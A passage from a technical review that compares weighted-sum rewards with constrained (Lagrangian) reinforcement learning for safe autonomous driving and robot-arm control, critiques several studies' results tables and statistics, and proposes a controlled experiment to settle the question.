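| TRPO with a multiplier | 27% | 1.57 |
| TD3 with a multiplier | 74% | 9.23 |
| Fixed penalty on the overrun | 73% | 4.29 |
| Long and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |

PPO, TRPO and TD3 are standard learning algorithms. The three versions with an ordinary multiplier share the same formulation, yet their costs differ by a factor of six and their completion rates range from 27% to 74%. The result of comparing a multiplier on one algorithm with a weight on another could therefore depend largely on which algorithms were chosen.

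The plain PPO car gains 10 points for arriving and loses 5 for leaving the lane, but its reward has no penalty for hitting another vehicle, so its high safety cost is weak evidence against weighted sums. The car trained with a fixed penalty on the overrun is a closer comparison, and it was not always less safe. In a separate test at junctions, its safety cost was 0.46 per trip, compared with 0.64 for the car with two constraints, although it completed 86% of trips, compared with 100%. Hu and colleagues repeated the test drives ten times, but the spread they report reflects variation between those drives, not between training runs.

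In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) used more realistic scenes, rebuilt in the MetaDrive simulator from traffic recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo and from the nuPlan dataset. The other vehicles react to the car. They trained five constrained learners, with four seeds each, with and without an added network that predicts how many steps remain before the next violation. A crash or leaving the road has a cost of 2. Each cell in the table gives the share of 1,000 test scenes in which the car reached its destination, followed by the average cost.

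| Learner | Waymo | Waymo, with predictor | nuPlan | nuPlan, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 88%, 2.00 | 82%, 1.52 | 79%, 3.26 | 78%, 1.33 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 81%, 2.03 | 90%, 1.54 | 72%, 1.57 | 66%, 1.15 |
| TRPO with a damped multiplier | 67%, 1.15 | 92%, 1.22 | 52%, 2.49 | 71%, 5.17 |
| Alternating reward and cost updates | 82%, 2.61 | 83%, 1.60 | 92%, 1.56 | 74%, 3.52 |
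| Penalty on the overrun | 89%, 1.96 | 93%, 1.25 | 78%, 3.24 | 85%, 2.75 |

The predictor reduced the cost for four of the five learners on the Waymo scenes. On nuPlan, it helped three and made the other two much worse. Without the predictor, the damped multiplier, which uses the extra terms Stooke and colleagues proposed, had the lowest cost on Waymo, but a third of its trips failed. Replaying the human driver's path gave a cost of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan. The safest learner's cost was about 7 times as high on Waymo and 16 times as high on nuPlan.

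Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that many of these differences are statistically significant, but their test compares results across the 1,000 scenes, not across the four training runs. It therefore can't show whether the ranking would hold after retraining. They also tested the Waymo-trained cars with noise added to the distance sensor. The cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise levels, while the version with the predictor stayed below 3. All five learners are constrained, so the study can't show whether a well-chosen weight would have done as well.

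*Brain-SAD* uses a constraint that changes with the traffic. A signal modelled on fear chooses between two policies, one for ordinary driving and one for emergencies. Its developers tested it at simulated junctions without traffic lights. At the busiest junction, the car avoided a collision on 97.1% of trips, compared with 96.7% for the best of 14 other methods. With three rounds of 150 trips, that difference is about two trips. The gap was a little larger on a course of six junctions in a row, at 94.0% against 92.2% for the best of three other methods.

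The *Brain-SAD* car achieved its safety record while driving assertively. At the middle of the three junctions, it finished fastest, but its median time-to-collision was 1.0 second, compared with 1.7 seconds for one rival. The developers also removed the cost from the ordinary-driving policy at this junction, and collisions rose from 2.7% to 6.4% of trips when that policy drove alone. This is evidence that the cost helps, but the test doesn't show that a constraint was the best way to use it, because the developers removed the cost completely instead of giving it a fixed weight.

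### A weight against a multiplier

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. Two of its baselines use the same kind of learner, a deep Q-network. One maximises a weighted combination of speed and collision penalties, and the other uses a Lagrange multiplier. In the adversarial scenarios, nearby vehicles may suddenly force their way into the car's lane. The table gives the share of test trips without a collision.

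| Scenario | Weighted sum | Multiplier | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road | 8.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% | 100% |
| Two-lane road, adversarial | 5.0% | 37.9% | 92.9% |
| Merging, adversarial | 62.0% | 48.7% | 95.4% |
| Exiting, adversarial | 27.5% | 64.2% | 92.7% |

The weighted sum and the multiplier each performed better three times. Neither baseline ever took the exit in the ordinary exiting scenario. The multiplier was clearly safer during training. Its learner's crash rate ranged from about 10% to 94%, while the weighted-sum learner crashed on at least 95% of its training trips in every scenario.

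This comparison doesn't settle the question, because Yan and colleagues don't report any search for a good weight. A car that crashes on more than 90% of trips along an ordinary two-lane road was probably given a bad weight or trained poorly. The multiplier's results are also too erratic to fairly represent what constrained learning can do.

The full system, MoE-RM-SRL, puts safety rules into the reward. At each step, the car's reward is its speed divided by the desired speed if it is keeping a safe distance, and zero otherwise. The safe distance allows for the vehicle in front braking as hard as it can. In the merging and exiting scenarios, a collision also subtracts 320 points. A trip lasts at most 320 steps and the car can gain at most about 1 point per step, so one collision cancels all the reward the car could have gained.

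But the system also checks each action against the safe-distance rules before the car takes it, and switches to another network if the action is unsafe. On the adversarial two-lane road, removing this check reduced the share of collision-free trips from 92.9% to 38.8%, while replacing the rule-based reward reduced it only to 87.1%. The check contributes much more to the system's safety than the reward does, so the system isn't good evidence for either side of the argument about weights.

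### Robot arms

*SafeDojo* compares its method, which trains robot arms inside a video generator, with six others on tasks with obstacles near the target object. Its method completed 64.5% of all tasks, and 53.25% without touching an obstacle. The corresponding figures were 54.25% and 45% for SafeVLA, another constrained method, and 60.6% and 44.9% for the best unconstrained method.

About 83% of the tasks completed by each of the two constrained methods, SafeDojo and SafeVLA, were free of collisions, compared with 74% or 75% for the four methods without a constraint or a safety filter. SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA therefore came from finishing more tasks. When the obstacles stood further from the target but in the arm's path, a situation missing from training, both had a safe success rate of about 49.5%. On a real arm, SafeDojo succeeded safely in 70% of attempts across five tasks, although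 the number of attempts was small.

The developers also compared an adjustable multiplier with a fixed one on a single task, starting both at 0.3. The fixed version completed more attempts (68%, against 60% for the adjustable version) but slightly fewer safely (46% against 48%). Even with 100 attempts each, chance alone would often produce a gap of several points in safe success, so this result does not show that either version is safer.

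The starting value mattered far more. With the adjustable multiplier, safe success was 38% when it started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which gave the multiplier little time to correct a bad start. In the chosen policy, the average predicted cost was 0.101 against a budget of 0.2. At that level, each update lowers the multiplier by 0.05 × 0.099, or about 0.005, so it would take some 80 updates to fall from 0.6 to 0.2. In such a short run, the multiplier behaves much like a fixed weight, and its starting value still has to be tuned.

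Ramirez and colleagues' classifiers were much less sensitive to the multiplier's settings, but their constraints applied to quantities a program can count exactly. SafeDojo instead has to rely on its safety head, which ranks a step with contact above a step without contact about 91% to 97% of the time.

### Driving policies trained on one reward

The strongest evidence for keeping safety in the reward comes from much larger projects. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) describes a driving policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of traffic in the simulator Gigaflow. The policy learned by *self-play*, with copies of itself controlling the other road users. Gigaflow produced 42 years of driving experience per hour on a computer with eight graphics processors.

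The reward adds points for reaching goals and deducts them for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, drifting in the lane and uncomfortable movements. It has no separate constraints. The trained policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents and beat the best earlier methods on three benchmarks, although its training used no human driving data.

Gigaflow also weakens the argument that tuning reward weights requires a new training run for each setting. Its simulated drivers have different reward weights, and the policy receives these weights as an input, so an engineer can change them after training and see how the driving changes. This makes it much quicker to find a weight that meets a limit, as long as one exists in the range used in training.

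In *CaRL*, Jaeger and colleagues (2025) also use a single reward, but a simpler one, based on completing the route. A serious violation ends the trip, so the car gets no further reward, and a lesser one multiplies the reward by a number below 1. They trained on 300 million samples in CARLA and 500 million in nuPlan. On a standard nuPlan test, their planner scored 91.3 out of 100 in recorded traffic and 90.6 in traffic that reacts, the best results for a learned planner. These scores combine safety with progress and comfort, so they don't give a collision rate.

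CaRL supports using a single reward, but not the ordinary weighted sum. Jaeger and colleagues found that a popular reward that added many terms stopped working when they increased the amount of data in each update, while performance kept improving with their own reward. Because their reward multiplies points instead of subtracting a fixed amount, a violation also takes more points from a car that has more to lose.

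Others have had trouble repeating Gigaflow's success. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes policies built on the same ideas and trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They crossed junctions without collisions in constructed tests, but they ignored stop signs, relied too much on other vehicles giving way, and exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines. Each of these faults is easier to explain by a missing or badly written rule than by a collision weight that was too low.

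*SPACeR* (2025) argues that drivers trained by self-play may fail to coordinate safely with humans, which is much the same objection Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised to simulators. Gigaflow's good results on recorded human traffic partly answer this objection, but recorded drivers can't respond to what the car does.

### Scale, simulator and learner

The single-reward project has a figure of 17.5 years between incidents, while the constrained cars in MetaDrive averaged more than one violation per trip. These results do not show that a single reward is safer, because the two projects differ in almost everything else.

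The experiments differ most in the amount of training. Yan and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps, Keswani and Bhattacharyya for 3.84 million, and Hu and colleagues for 10 million. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained its own version of the Gigaflow driver for 25 billion steps, counted across all vehicles. If a half-trained car crashes once in 100,000 steps, a run of 3.84 million steps contains about 38 crashes, while one of 25 billion contains 250,000. The larger run avoided much of the shortage of accidents that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described, and a constrained learner with the same experience might have avoided it too.

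The driving tasks also differ between the simulators. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps, with road users that all move in the same way. *SHRED* (2026) reports that even pedestrians and cyclists follow the same equations of motion as cars. In MetaDrive, Hu and colleagues gave each section of road an 80% chance of containing an accident. An incident rate from one simulator can't be converted into a rate for the other.

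Self-play may not be the reason for the good results. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a self-play policy that controls up to ten other vehicles with one that controls only its own car. Across six tests, the self-play versions averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 points, about the same as the single-car version, even though they trained for twice as many updates.

The learning method can make a bigger difference than the objective. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* also trains drivers that see only images. In the same simulator, the student reached a given driving score in roughly 3,000 times fewer steps when it learned from the actions a trained teacher would have taken in each situation than when it used reinforcement learning. If a comparison changes both the learning method and the objective, researchers could easily mistake an effect of this size for the benefit of a constraint or of a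 single reward.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would change only the objective and keep the same simulator, network, learning algorithm and traffic. It would compare a weighted sum, a Lagrangian method, a penalty on the amount over the safety limit, a multiplicative reward like CaRL's and a priority ordering. Each version would get the same number of tuning runs, perhaps 20. Either all versions or none would have a per-step safety check, because the check in Yan and colleagues' system had a larger effect than the reward.

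The researchers would fix the safety limit before training and tune each version on one set of roads. They would then retrain each version with its chosen settings, using ten new seeds, and test it on different roads. They would test the final policies because picking the best policy from each training run would hide oscillation that an engineer has to deal with. The main result would be each version's return at the same measured violation rate, for several limits from loose to strict.

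Researchers would also have to vary the conditions that matter in theory. One is the shape of the trade-off, which affects whether a fixed weight can match a constraint. Another is the number of requirements, since Roy and colleagues' search for weights failed with three. Training should range from 10 million steps to several billion, to see whether any advantage disappears with scale. Finally, they should change the other drivers' behaviour without retuning anything, as Kamran and colleagues did.

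Most of these studies ran far too few trips to compare collision rates reliably. A car that completes 100 trips without a collision could still have a true collision rate of nearly 3%. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 2%, researchers need about 2,300 independent trips for each version. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. Researchers can run this many trips in simulation, but they also have to repeat the training, because they can't predict how the next training run would turn out from even a million test drives with one policy.
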